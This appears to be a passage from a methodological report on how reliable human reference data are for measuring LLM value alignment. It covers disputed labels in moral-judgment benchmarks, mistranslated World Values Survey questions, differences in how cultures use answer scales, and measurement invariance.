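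Discarding disputed items also narrows what the score means. A model could get every item in ETHICS right and still give any answer on capital punishment. But a wrong answer on a truly clear-cut item is better evidence of misalignment than one on a disputed item, because it departs from what nearly everyone thinks.

### What relabelling found

Researchers can check labels by asking new people to judge the same items. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) reports a check in which two academically trained philosophers judged 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics parts of ETHICS. The philosophers disagreed with the official label on 19 percent of the utilitarianism pairs. With 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 12 to 28 percent. The utilitarianism part also had the weakest agreement rule,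 requiring only four of seven judges to agree.

They argue that their labels are more expert than the crowdworkers'. That is a good argument for questions about moral theory, but the utilitarianism part is about which of two events a typical American would find more pleasant, and philosophers have no obvious advantage there. The 19 percent is better read as disagreement between two sets of judges than as an error rate. The paper also doesn't report how often the two philosophers agreed.

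Their other findings are harder to dismiss. They judged that 17 percent of the utilitarianism prompts and 8 percent of the deontology prompts needed more context to answer. Another 18 percent of the deontology prompts didn't test ethics, because anyone who knew what was physically impossible could answer them. They also object to the names of the parts. Many utilitarians care about more than pleasure. Some also want people to follow rules, so a high score on the deontology part does not show that a model favours deontology over utilitarianism.

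Ying and colleagues relabelled a wider range of tests, taking 30 randomly chosen items from each of nine benchmarks. Agreement with the official labels averaged 69.7 percent. The nine benchmarks don't include ETHICS, but two are about morality. Agreement was 72 percent on the one about moral permissibility and 88 percent on the one called "simple ethical questions".

Participants answered with sliders from 0 to 100. On yes-or-no items, the researchers counted any rating on the label's side of 50 as agreement, so a 51 counted as much as a 100, which hides a lot of hesitation. One of the simple ethical questions is about how to respond to a man who often promotes his political views in public: try to change his mind, beat him to death, or imprison everyone who shares his views. Almost everyone rated the first option highest, but most gave it only 50 to 80, perhaps because they doubted that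 anyone should try to change his politics. A moral permissibility item, much like the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, is about whether a driverless car with failed brakes should continue. The official answer is "no", but participants were unsure.

An agreement rate of 72 percent could mean that people split 72 to 28 on every item, with the label always on the larger side, or that they agreed unanimously on every item and 28 percent of the labels were wrong. A model that always gave the majority view would score 100 percent in the first case and 72 percent in the second. Ying and colleagues found some items that divided people and others whose labels look mistaken. For example, participants rated the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as fairly supportive, averaging 69 out of 100, but its label is "unsupportive". Each moral permissibility item got only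 about 11 judgments, enough to expose a glaring mistake but too few to tell which side of a closely divided question has the majority.

Careless participants probably explain little of the disagreement. If one in ten had moved the slider at random on the moral permissibility items, agreement among the others would still have been only about 74 percent. The paper's description of 45 percent agreement on whether comments are supportive as below chance seems wrong. It puts chance at 50 percent, but the researchers sorted those answers into three equal bands, so chance is about 33 percent.

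### When people and models agree for different reasons

Even a correct label doesn't show why people chose it. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, that seemed to require moral judgment and not just factual knowledge or attention to wording. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item. For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, they also chose reasons from a fixed list. Seven models did the same.

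Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority label on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of items. Two annotators gave the same label 88.1 percent of the time. Whether the models could have done better depends on how the human disagreement is spread across items. If people disagreed equally on every item, about 94 percent would hold the majority view on each one. The majority label from three annotators would then match that view 99 percent of the time, and the models would be about ten points below the highest expected score. If people were evenly split on 24 percent of items and unanimous on the rest, the highest expected score would be about 88 percent, which the models have already reached. The average agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a dataset should report agreement for each item.

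Annotators and models differed more in their reasons than in their labels. In one deontology item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the deontology items, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, for 37.9 percent of their reasons, while the three large commercial models chose "morally wrong" for 57 percent of theirs. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than the annotators did.

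Machidon and colleagues conclude that matching labels can be misleadingly reassuring. Their results support that, but people also differ a lot from each other:

| Reasons compared | Measure | Two annotators | Annotator and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles, commonsense morality | Overlap | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Moral principles, deontology | Overlap | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse, deontology | Agreement | 0.632 | 0.537 |
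| Reason for the verdict, justice | Agreement | 0.727 | 0.648 |

Overlap is the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that either chose. If one person picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, their overlap is 1/3. On deontology principles, a person and a model overlap only slightly less than two people do. The model figures include four smaller open models, which may lower them. The stronger evidence is that models consistently favour certain reasons, such as "morally wrong" in deontology, but the comparison is with five people from a broadly Central European background. The researchers acknowledge that the stated reasons do not show what caused a model's answer.

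### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger than ETHICS, with 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used it to train Delphi, a model that reads a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and returns a verdict such as "it's bad". Most of the judgments come from existing datasets, which the team converted into questions and answers with templates. According to the team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), about 1.5 million judgments come from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social rules, and 21,000 come from ETHICS. Any mistakes in those datasets' labels carry over into the Norm Bank, so a model's scores on ETHICS and the Norm Bank are not fully independent.

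Delphi matched the labels on new Norm Bank items 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The team took the low scores as a sign that general-purpose models have limited moral sense. However, GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 percent when its prompt included some examples. Examples can quickly teach a model the format and the annotators' usual wording, but they are unlikely to give it a new morality. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from the form of the answers. Delphi also had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of labels.

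Talat, Blix and colleagues criticized the Norm Bank in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), published a month after the Delphi paper, and expanded their response in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They point out that some of the judgments are not about morality. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" in the sense of unhealthy, and a rule against coffee for Mormons is religious. Short phrases also leave out context that could change the verdict. Where the source datasets report who the annotators were, most were white and American.

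Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight. They argue that morality has no comparable quantity to measure, so a majority label only records what is popular. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. They also argue that an output such as "it's wrong" is an instruction about how to act, even if the model's developers intended only to describe opinion.

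The Delphi team accepts part of this criticism in its 2025 paper. It describes the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgments, mostly those of educated white Americans, and says it does not necessarily endorse them. It also agrees that crowds share prejudices and that a model needs principles imposed from above to correct them. But the team defends starting from many people's judgments, arguing that a system built only on rules would depend more on the researchers' own values.

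Talat and colleagues are right that a label cannot establish what is moral. The Norm Bank is still useful as human reference data, because a claim of misalignment requires only a record of what some group thinks, but the claim then applies only to that group. The 2021 paper says that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 percent of the time. The later paper says, more accurately, that Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels.

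### Whether disagreement is error or information

Hendrycks and colleagues treat disagreement among judges mainly as a sign that an item does not belong in the test. Their strongest reason is that labels from careless or confused judges would penalise good models. Some disagreement is error of this kind, and answers written by chatbots are another source of error.

Ying and colleagues argue that researchers should keep disagreement in the data when testing whether a model resembles people. On some items, their participants clustered at opposite ends of the scale and reported high confidence in their answers. Random clicking would not explain why this happened on particular items, although it could produce answers at both ends. The researchers also cite work on image recognition, in which models trained on the full spread of human labels did better on unfamiliar images than models trained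 only on the majority label. This improvement suggests that the disagreement among labelers was not pure noise.

Ying and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers take labels from people's actual answers, with samples large enough for the results to replicate, and compare models with the whole distribution of answers. They also recommend letting each person express degrees of belief, since one person can be torn between answers, as a population can. Developers should start from an explicit theory of the ability they want to test and use realistic tasks, including ambiguous ones. Ying and colleagues concede that collecting this much human data is expensive. They also warn that people may disagree only because a question is badly worded, in which case their disagreement is weak evidence about their values.

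Asking the same people again would help to separate noise from lasting differences between them. If someone calls an action wrong today and acceptable next week, the difference is mostly noise. If people stick to opposing answers, they either disagree about the action or understand the question differently, and asking them to explain their answers would show which. Few moral judgment datasets include such a check. Researchers can at least publish every judge's answer, so that others can try different rules for choosing the label.

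Researchers can also test whether a finding depends on the labels, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* They had an AI model rate 229 acts on a five-level scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, then asked three people to rate the same acts without seeing its ratings. The median human rating matched the AI's on 207 acts and differed by more than one level on only one. They mainly found that models give extra weight to an extreme good deed when judging a person who has also done a minor wrong. This result held for all ten models tested when they replaced the AI's ratings with the human ones.

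## Check that translated questions ask the same thing

People may give different answers because they disagree or because they were asked different questions. Most respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) answer translated questions, and researchers who put those questions to a model often add their own translations. An error in either set of translations can make the model's answers differ from a population's for reasons unrelated to values.

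### Three ways a translation can fail

Some translations contain plain mistakes. One national team in the European Social Survey (ESS) translated "wealthy" as "healthy", and other teams that shared its language copied the error. *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)* of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines gives this example and another in which "wanting a job" became "waiting for a job".

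Other translations are accurate but have connotations that the original lacks. In the WVS's European sister survey, Spain's answers to a question about loyalty did not fit the rest of its results. The Spanish word for loyalty also suggested sexual faithfulness.

Answer labels can also differ in strength. If a translator uses "very good" where the original has "extremely good", people with milder opinions will choose the end of the scale. The weaker label affects every question that uses the same scale, not just one as a mistranslated noun would.

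### How survey teams guard against errors

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) recommend team translation, the method the ESS uses. Two translators each produce a draft independently and note anything they are unsure about. They then discuss both drafts with a reviewer, and an adjudicator decides when the translation is ready for testing. The team tests the translation on respondents, revises it and documents its decisions. Discussing the drafts aloud helps catch words that people write but rarely say.

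In back-translation, an older method, one person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. Mohler and colleagues say that this is no longer in line with translation research. Back-translation would have caught the problem with "healthy", but the Spanish word for loyalty would probably have been translated back as "loyalty", so the comparison would have shown no problem. A clumsy word-for-word translation may even match the original English more closely, once translated back, than a natural one. Back-translation is still a useful extra check for gross errors, but it reveals little about how respondents will understand a question.

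*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* explains that WVS teams reuse their earlier translations of repeated questions so that a change in wording isn't mistaken for a change in opinion. If the first translation was wrong, the team has to either repeat the error or correct it and lose the comparison with earlier surveys.

### Support for army rule in Vietnam

In 2001, 99 percent of World Values Survey (WVS) respondents in Vietnam appeared to favour army rule, but in the next round only about a third did. The sociologist Charles Kurzman explained the fall in a 2014 article, now on the website Good Authority. The English question was about "having the army rule", but the Vietnamese version was about "the role of the military". Respondents who approved may have meant only that the army did its job well.

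Kurzman found similar problems in other countries:

| Country | Earlier wording, in English | In favour | Later wording, in English | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The role of the military (2001) | 99% | Unknown (2006) | About 33% |
| Iran | Strong government (2000) | About 83% | Military government (2007) | About 33% |
| Albania | Having military rules (1998) | About 83% | Having a military regime (2002) | About 13% |
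| Indonesia | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces (2001) | 96% | The same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
| Jordan | Army rule (2001) | 59% | Army rule (2007) | 74% |

He could not find the 2006 Vietnamese questionnaire, so he inferred that its wording had changed. The answers to related questions support this inference. In 2001, a question about a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections was mistranslated as "the role of a leader", and 99 percent approved, compared with 9 percent in 2006. Approval of rule by experts, which was similarly mistranslated in 2001, fell from 98 to 33 percent. Approval of democracy stayed above 90 percent, as one would expect, since people who like democracy will also approve of its "role".

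A real change in values is much less likely. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, two leading figures in the WVS, argue that a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, which takes far longer than five years.

The same thing can happen with questions that aren't about politics. In 1996, the Spanish wording for unselfishness was "thinking of others, altruism", and 16 percent of Peruvians chose it as an important quality for children to learn. Five years later the wording was "solidarity", and 50 percent chose it.

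A translation can depart from the English without being wrong. Jon Mellon, a political scientist, examined nine translations of a question about a society in which "ideas count more than money". The Polish and Russian versions said "ideals", and the Chinese version used a word closer to "spirit". Kurzman acknowledges that these words may express the intended contrast with money better than a literal translation would.

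### What a mistranslation does to a model's score

Suppose a model always rejects army rule. It would be 99 points from the Vietnamese public on the 2001 figures but about 33 points away on the next round's. Up to 66 points of the first gap could therefore come from the wording, and a researcher with only the 2001 data could not detect this.

If the model also rejects strong leaders and rule by experts, the errors could be as large as 66, 90 and 65 points on those three questions and close to zero on democracy, an average of about 55 points across the four. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* averages over 144 questions, so the same three errors would add only about 1.5 points to its average. Mistranslation is therefore a much greater danger to a claim about one topic than to an overall score.

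An implausible jump between waves is one warning sign. With about 1,000 people in each wave, the margin of error on a change is roughly 4 to 6 points, so sampling chance cannot explain falls of 50 points or more. In Jordan, one figure moved 15 points with the same wording, so a moderate change is weak evidence of a change in wording. A large change may also be real. Approval of army rule in Pakistan fell from 40 percent in 1997 to 4 percent in 2001, but there was a military coup in between, and Kurzman could not find the questionnaires online.

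An extreme outlier is another warning sign. Indonesia's figure barely changed because both versions asked about rules for the army, so the error was noticeable only because the figure was so high. A translation that shifts the answers by ten points in every wave would show neither sign.

Researchers can easily invent an explanation for an outlier. Inglehart and Welzel suggested that the Vietnamese supported army rule because the army was a symbol of national liberation. They argued that a country's political institutions depend more on values of self-expression than on stated support for democracy. Keeping Vietnam in their analysis weakened this argument, because they found a weak correlation between institutions and support for democracy that disappeared without Vietnam. Kurzman points out that correcting the error would have strengthened their conclusion. Similarly, removing bad questions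 from a comparison with a model could make the remaining gap more convincing.

### Problems in later waves

Kurzman's figures end with the 2006–2007 round, but most AI studies use the seventh wave. For *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) had native speakers compare that wave's English questionnaire with the versions respondents heard. The English statement is "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer". In the Vietnamese version, the children suffer when a mother "spends too much time working", which even someone who approves of working mothers could accept. A model that rejects the English statement would probably seem to disagree with Vietnamese respondents more than it does.

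In Hausa, a word for crime means terrorism. The Swahili word for religion, "imani", does not fully convey the idea. The Chinese version left out "long-term care" from one question and "for a man" from another. It also omitted 18 questions, including some on elections and civil war, so an overall score for China covers a less political set of questions than a score for most other countries.

These notes point to possible translation problems, but nobody has measured how much each wording changed the answers. A native speaker can also be too strict. The Russian reviewer objected that "domashnyaya khozyayka" means something like an owner who is at home, but it is an ordinary Russian term for a housewife. Having two or more reviewers per language would make such notes more reliable.

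Sometimes the questions differ on purpose. In the fifth wave of the World Values Survey, teams in Islamic societies were supposed to follow a note in the master questionnaire and ask how often people pray instead of how often they attend services. Rudnev, in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked the questionnaires with Google Translate and found that only Morocco and Malaysia clearly made this change. Most of the others asked about attendance, and Jordan asked about both. Mali's translators copied the note into the French questionnaire. The dataset still stores all the answers as one variable. Rudnev does not speak the languages, so some details may be wrong, but anybody can do the same check for the few questions on which a claim depends.

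### Answer labels and the language of the interview

The strength of answer labels affects which answers people choose. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, analysed International Social Survey Programme data from more than 40 countries. On the survey's five-point scale, the label between "strongly agree" and the midpoint was "agree" in some languages and something like "somewhat agree" in others, and the "disagree" side differed in the same way. Where the labels had the extra word, more people chose the ends of the scale. Someone who simply agrees may find "somewhat agree" too weak and choose "strongly agree" instead. The extra word did not make people more inclined to agree in general.

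If one respondent in ten moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" for this reason, the normalised Wasserstein distance between the model and the population could change by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on that question. The change would not average out over many questions if they used the same labels and opinion leaned the same way on all of them. Mohler and colleagues mention a similar result for health ratings, where inconsistent translations of "fair" led to different patterns of answers across surveys in four countries.

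The language of an interview may affect answers even when the translation is good, because a word and its translation can bring different memories to mind or make an answer seem more or less acceptable. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) tested 21 ESS questions about personal values and found them more comparable between countries that shared a language than between countries that did not. But countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, often share much of their culture too. Randomly assigning bilingual people to one language or the other would separate the effect of the questionnaire's language from that of culture.

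### Translating the question for the model

A language model can answer each question with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can ask it the same question in many languages, but they have not always used the questions that people answered. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) turned the English WVS questions into sentences with a missing word and machine-translated them into other languages. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of each of 30 WVS questions, then used machine translation into Arabic and had native speakers edit the results. The test of driverless-car dilemmas in 107 languages also used machine translation.

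Durmus and colleagues had the model itself translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, because human translations did not exist for all of them, and native speakers on the team checked the results. Translating the questions did not move the model's answers towards those of the Russian, Chinese or Turkish public. In one example, about calls for violent protest, the English options are that people should be able to say such things publicly or that the government "should be able to prevent" them. The Turkish prompt keeps "should" in the first option, but its second is closer to "the government can prevent" them, which sounds more like a statement of fact than an opinion. The model chose the free-speech option, while 57 percent of Turkish respondents had chosen the government one. Some of that mismatch may come from the translation, even though native speakers had approved it.

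Other studies prompt the model in English whichever country they compare it with. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared answers to English prompts with survey data from many countries, and acknowledges that the results may depend on the language. In such a comparison, Americans answered questions worded almost the same as the model's, while Egyptians answered a translation.

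More recent studies handle translation more carefully. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, used human translators, measured how well the translators agreed, and tested models in both English and a local language, such as Hindi for India. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three reviewers per language rated 100 translated questions on whether they kept the full meaning, including the strength of the answer labels, and whether people would respond to them as they would to the English.

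The comparison is fairest when the model gets the exact wording that respondents heard, even if it is a poor translation. A model given the 2001 Vietnamese question might well approve of "the role of the military", as nearly all respondents in Vietnam did. That comparison would be sound, but it still wouldn't measure support for army rule.

### How much the prompt's wording and language matter

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* used the official WVS questionnaires in eight languages and only countries where all interviews were in one language. Switching from English to the country's own language brought models closer to its people's opinions in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837, where 1 is a perfect match, which is about as large as the answer-label effect in the example above.

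The rise is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it matters more when researchers rank countries. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, a difference of 0.11. Asking it in Chinese raised its score for China by 0.03, more than a quarter of that difference. English prompts may therefore exaggerate how much closer models are to English-speaking countries. The improvement conflicts with what Durmus and colleagues found, but they tested one older model with different translations and a different measure. The improvement also varies between models. Libovický found that the correlation between using a country's language and matching its answers reached 0.37 for EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, and was weaker for the Chinese model Qwen.

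None of these results shows what happens when the language stays the same but the translation changes. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri tested this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French, first using the official versions and then new translations by the program DeepL.

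For nearly every model, answers to the two translations correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 across the statements. In the paper's tables, changing the translation moved a model's position by 0.4 points on average and by 1.0 at most. Changing from English to Spanish or French moved it by 1.4 on average, about three times as much. Some of the 0.4 may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers tested the two translations in separate sessions.

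Individual results were less stable. Of 13 differences between languages that did not depend on a few statements, 12 remained with the new translation. But while the official versions put Qwen-2.5 slightly further left on economics in Spanish than in French, the new ones put it further right. Rewording the English statements moved four of the five models by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic scale, again in separate sessions. Nguyen and Ahmad found similar sensitivity with WVS questions, where changing only the prompt's tone moved one model by as much as the distance between some countries.

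Changing the language also affected which model looked more left-wing or more libertarian. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order when the questions were in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so their study can't show which version brings a model's answers closer to those of Spanish or French speakers. They also cite a study of five Western European languages that found almost no differences, so the effect depends on the questions and the models.

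Switching a model to another language does not necessarily make it more like the people who speak that language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally, and the researchers measured where its neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. Language, mostly in combination with the topic, explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But the differences between languages matched cultural values no better than chance.

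All the prompts in that study came from a single translation, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the translator's choice of words. Differences between topics, models and languages made up only 12 percent of the total variation. The other 88 percent was between passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. A score based on one wording per question is therefore weak evidence of how a model would answer the same question worded another way, in any language.

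## Check whether groups use answer scales in the same way

Two people can read the same well-translated question, hold the same opinion and still choose different answers. One chooses "strongly agree" for anything she broadly accepts, while the other reserves it for matters of conscience. Survey researchers call this habit a response style. If a whole population shares one, it shifts the national average, so a model will look closer to or further from that population for reasons unrelated to values.

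### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they are about, which psychologists call acquiescence. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) reviews earlier studies that found acquiescence to be more common among older and less educated people and in poorer countries.

Suppose 70 percent of people in a country agree that a strong economy matters more than democracy, and 50 percent agree that democracy matters more. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. If everyone who didn't agree with the second statement disagreed with it, 50 percent favored the economy on that question. Averaging this with the 70 percent from the first question gives a balanced estimate of 60 percent. This assumes that the habit of agreeing with statements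 regardless of content adds equally to both answers, here 10 points each (60 + 10 = 70 and 40 + 10 = 50). A model that chose the economy 60 percent of the time would match the balanced estimate but look 10 points off if the survey had included only the first statement.

To estimate how much a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content affects differences between countries, Fischer and colleagues collected national averages on 18 measures, including anxiety, self-esteem and commitment to an employer. If people in some countries have a stronger tendency to agree, those countries should have higher averages on all the measures. The average correlation across the 153 pairs of measures was 0.096, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.146. If this tendency were the only thing connecting the measures, it would account for about a tenth of the variation between countries.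 The true share may be higher, because some questionnaires mix positive and negative statements, which cancels out much of the effect.

Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, found a stronger link in 60 countries from the sixth wave of the WVS. Respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy. Agreeing style explained 25.7 percent of the variation between countries in ratings of religious authorities interpreting the laws, and 20 percent in ratings of the army taking over from an incompetent government. Sokolov measured the style with questions about science and religion, so the first figure may partly reflect religious belief. Country averages also contain plenty of real information. A country's religiosity alone explained 53.4 percent of the variation on the first question, and state repression alone explained 63.5 percent on the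 second.

Researchers can't measure a country's tendency to agree in one survey and subtract it from the results of another. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* reports that who agrees most depends on the type of question. Agreement was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance when people rated how similar they were to a described person, but not for the other type of question.

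### People who choose the ends or the middle

Some people favour the ends of a scale (extreme response style) and others favour the centre (midpoint style). *Toward a unification of acquiescent, extreme, and midpoint response styles* (2014) combined eight multi-country surveys and found that these two styles share a common factor with acquiescent style, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A country's score on one style therefore helps to predict its scores on the others.

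Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, calculates how much differences in scale use could distort a comparison between groups. If two populations are equally favourable to something, but nearly everyone in the first answers "strongly agree" (4 on a four-point scale) and nearly everyone in the second answers "agree" (3), their averages differ by almost a full point, a third of the scale's range.

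A less extreme case can still mislead. Suppose everyone in both countries agrees, but 80 percent of people in the first and 20 percent in the second choose "strongly agree" rather than "agree". For a model that always answers "agree", the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 from the first country and 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07 from the second, so the model looks four times as far from the first. Counting only whether people agree or disagree, as Rystrøm and colleagues did, would remove this difference, but it would also remove any real difference in how strongly people feel.

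Extreme answers may sometimes reflect confidence rather than habit. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) reports that respondents who had studied differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, but not to questions about performance. This was probably because they felt surer of their answers about behaviour.

### Approved answers and safe answers

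Socially desirable answering means choosing the answer that other people will approve of. Some people do this on purpose, while others sincerely believe a flattering view of themselves. Unlike agreeing style, it depends on what the question is about.

The habit of flattering oneself varies between cultures. In 2007 Steven Heine and Takeshi Hamamura combined 91 comparisons and found that Westerners viewed themselves more favourably than East Asians did, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. If self-views follow a normal distribution, about 80 percent of East Asians would score below the average Westerner. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) estimated this flattery, or halo bias, in a comparison of Americans and Japanese and corrected for it. After the correction, the Japanese scored as more conscientious, more extraverted and less neurotic than the Americans.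 A researcher who scores a model against American personality norms may therefore be comparing it with people who rate themselves generously.

Under authoritarian rule, a respondent may also fear punishment for an honest answer. Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people conceal their views. Each person reports how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of the sample gets one extra statement, such as one supporting the government. If the average count is 2.0 without it and 2.6 with it, about 60 percent of people support the government.

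Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 percent of people in China said they approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in list experiments. The gap was much smaller in Russia in early 2015, when Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to estimate support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within 10 points of the direct answers. How much people conceal their views therefore differs a lot even between authoritarian countries.

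Whether answers are comparable also depends on the topic. Marcus Tannenberg compared people in 37 African countries who thought the government had sponsored a survey with people who did not. In the more autocratic countries, those who thought so reported more trust in the government and more approval of it, but their answers to apolitical questions did not differ systematically. A gap between a model and the Chinese public on trust in government is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference in views than a similar gap on how to raise children.

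### People who compare themselves with their neighbours

When people rate how hard-working they are, they have no fixed standard to use, so they compare themselves with those around them. In a country where everyone works hard, someone who works as hard as their neighbours may choose the middle of the scale. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it can hide a real difference between countries.

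Heine, Lehman and colleagues report in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning that they give more weight to the group. People's ratings of themselves on standard scales did not show this difference. When the researchers told people whom to compare themselves with, the expected difference grew. People from different cultural backgrounds within one country also differed more than people in different countries did, as we would expect if people in the same country judge themselves by the same standard.

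The experiment with different comparison groups doesn't depend on the experts' judgment about collectivism, which could have been wrong. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* reports a similar problem with conscientiousness. Behaviour and demographic facts that should go with conscientiousness closely matched countries' reputations for it, but did not match people's ratings of themselves or of people they knew. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, because a country's reputation may only reflect how rich or punctual it looks. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* points out that researchers have discussed the effect far more than they have tested it.

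### What measurement invariance requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers usually test it with a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The loading is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit. The intercept is the answer a person with an attitude of zero would give, and the error is the effect of anything else particular to that person on that day. In the table, three countries have the same average attitude, and the errors average zero.

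| Country | Average attitude | Intercept | Loading | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 4 = 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 + 1.25 × 4 = 6 |

Suppose people in countries A, B and C hold the same attitude but answer the question differently. A model that answers 5 could match country A exactly and be a point away from B and C. People in B may tend to agree with statements regardless of content, or the translation may be easier to agree with. In C, the same change in attitude moves people further along the scale than it does in A.

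Configural invariance, the weakest level, means that the same questions group together in every country. If approval of divorce and approval of abortion reflect one attitude in Sweden but are unrelated in Egypt, configural invariance fails and a combined score doesn't mean the same thing in both countries. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, meaning that each question is tied equally strongly to the underlying attitude in every country. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether education is linked to tolerance equally strongly in both countries. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, so that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average wherever they live. Researchers need this level to compare countries' averages.

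To run these tests, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. With only one question, they have to assume that it works the same way in every group. Many studies that compare people with AI models score each survey question separately, so they rely on this assumption for every question.

### What tests of the World Values Survey found

Wightman and colleagues note that several AI studies place models within frameworks of values such as the one Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built on the WVS. Tests of invariance are directly relevant to those studies.

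José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested four of the framework's scales with WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that most are comparable only among a few rich Western societies. Sokolov points out that they covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with just one country in three of those four. Alemán and Woods also tested a shortened version of Welzel's index of emancipative values, which measures how much people want freedom and equal rights.

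Sokolov tested all twelve questions of that index in all ten zones. They cover four topics, which are independence and obedience in children, sexual and reproductive choice, equality between men and women, and people's say in public life. The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one question was linked to its topic very weakly or in the wrong direction. The pattern of links differed even among the three zones that contain the most developed countries.

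The three questions on choice, about how acceptable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are, performed much better. All three were strongly linked to the underlying attitude in every zone. Using a test that allows small differences between countries, Sokolov found them comparable across all WVS countries. A claim that a model is more permissive about abortion and divorce than a certain country therefore has a firmer basis than a claim about the model's "emancipative values".

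In Sokolov's 2021 study of ideas about democracy, questions about free elections, civil rights and women's rights went together in all 60 countries, but their intercepts did not match. The intercept for civil rights deviated in 33 countries, and those for the other two in 22 and 23. Questions about religious authority, army takeovers and obedience to rulers failed configural invariance.

Differences between surveys can be as large as differences between populations. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, September 2026) placed 2.13 million people from 155 countries on common scales, using 1,378 questions from many surveys. In all eight countries that took part in both the latest wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) and the eleventh round of the European Social Survey (ESS), ESS respondents appeared more socially conservative than WVS respondents, by an average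 of 0.66 standard deviations. By comparison, people over 65 were 0.25 standard deviations more conservative than people under 30 in the typical country.

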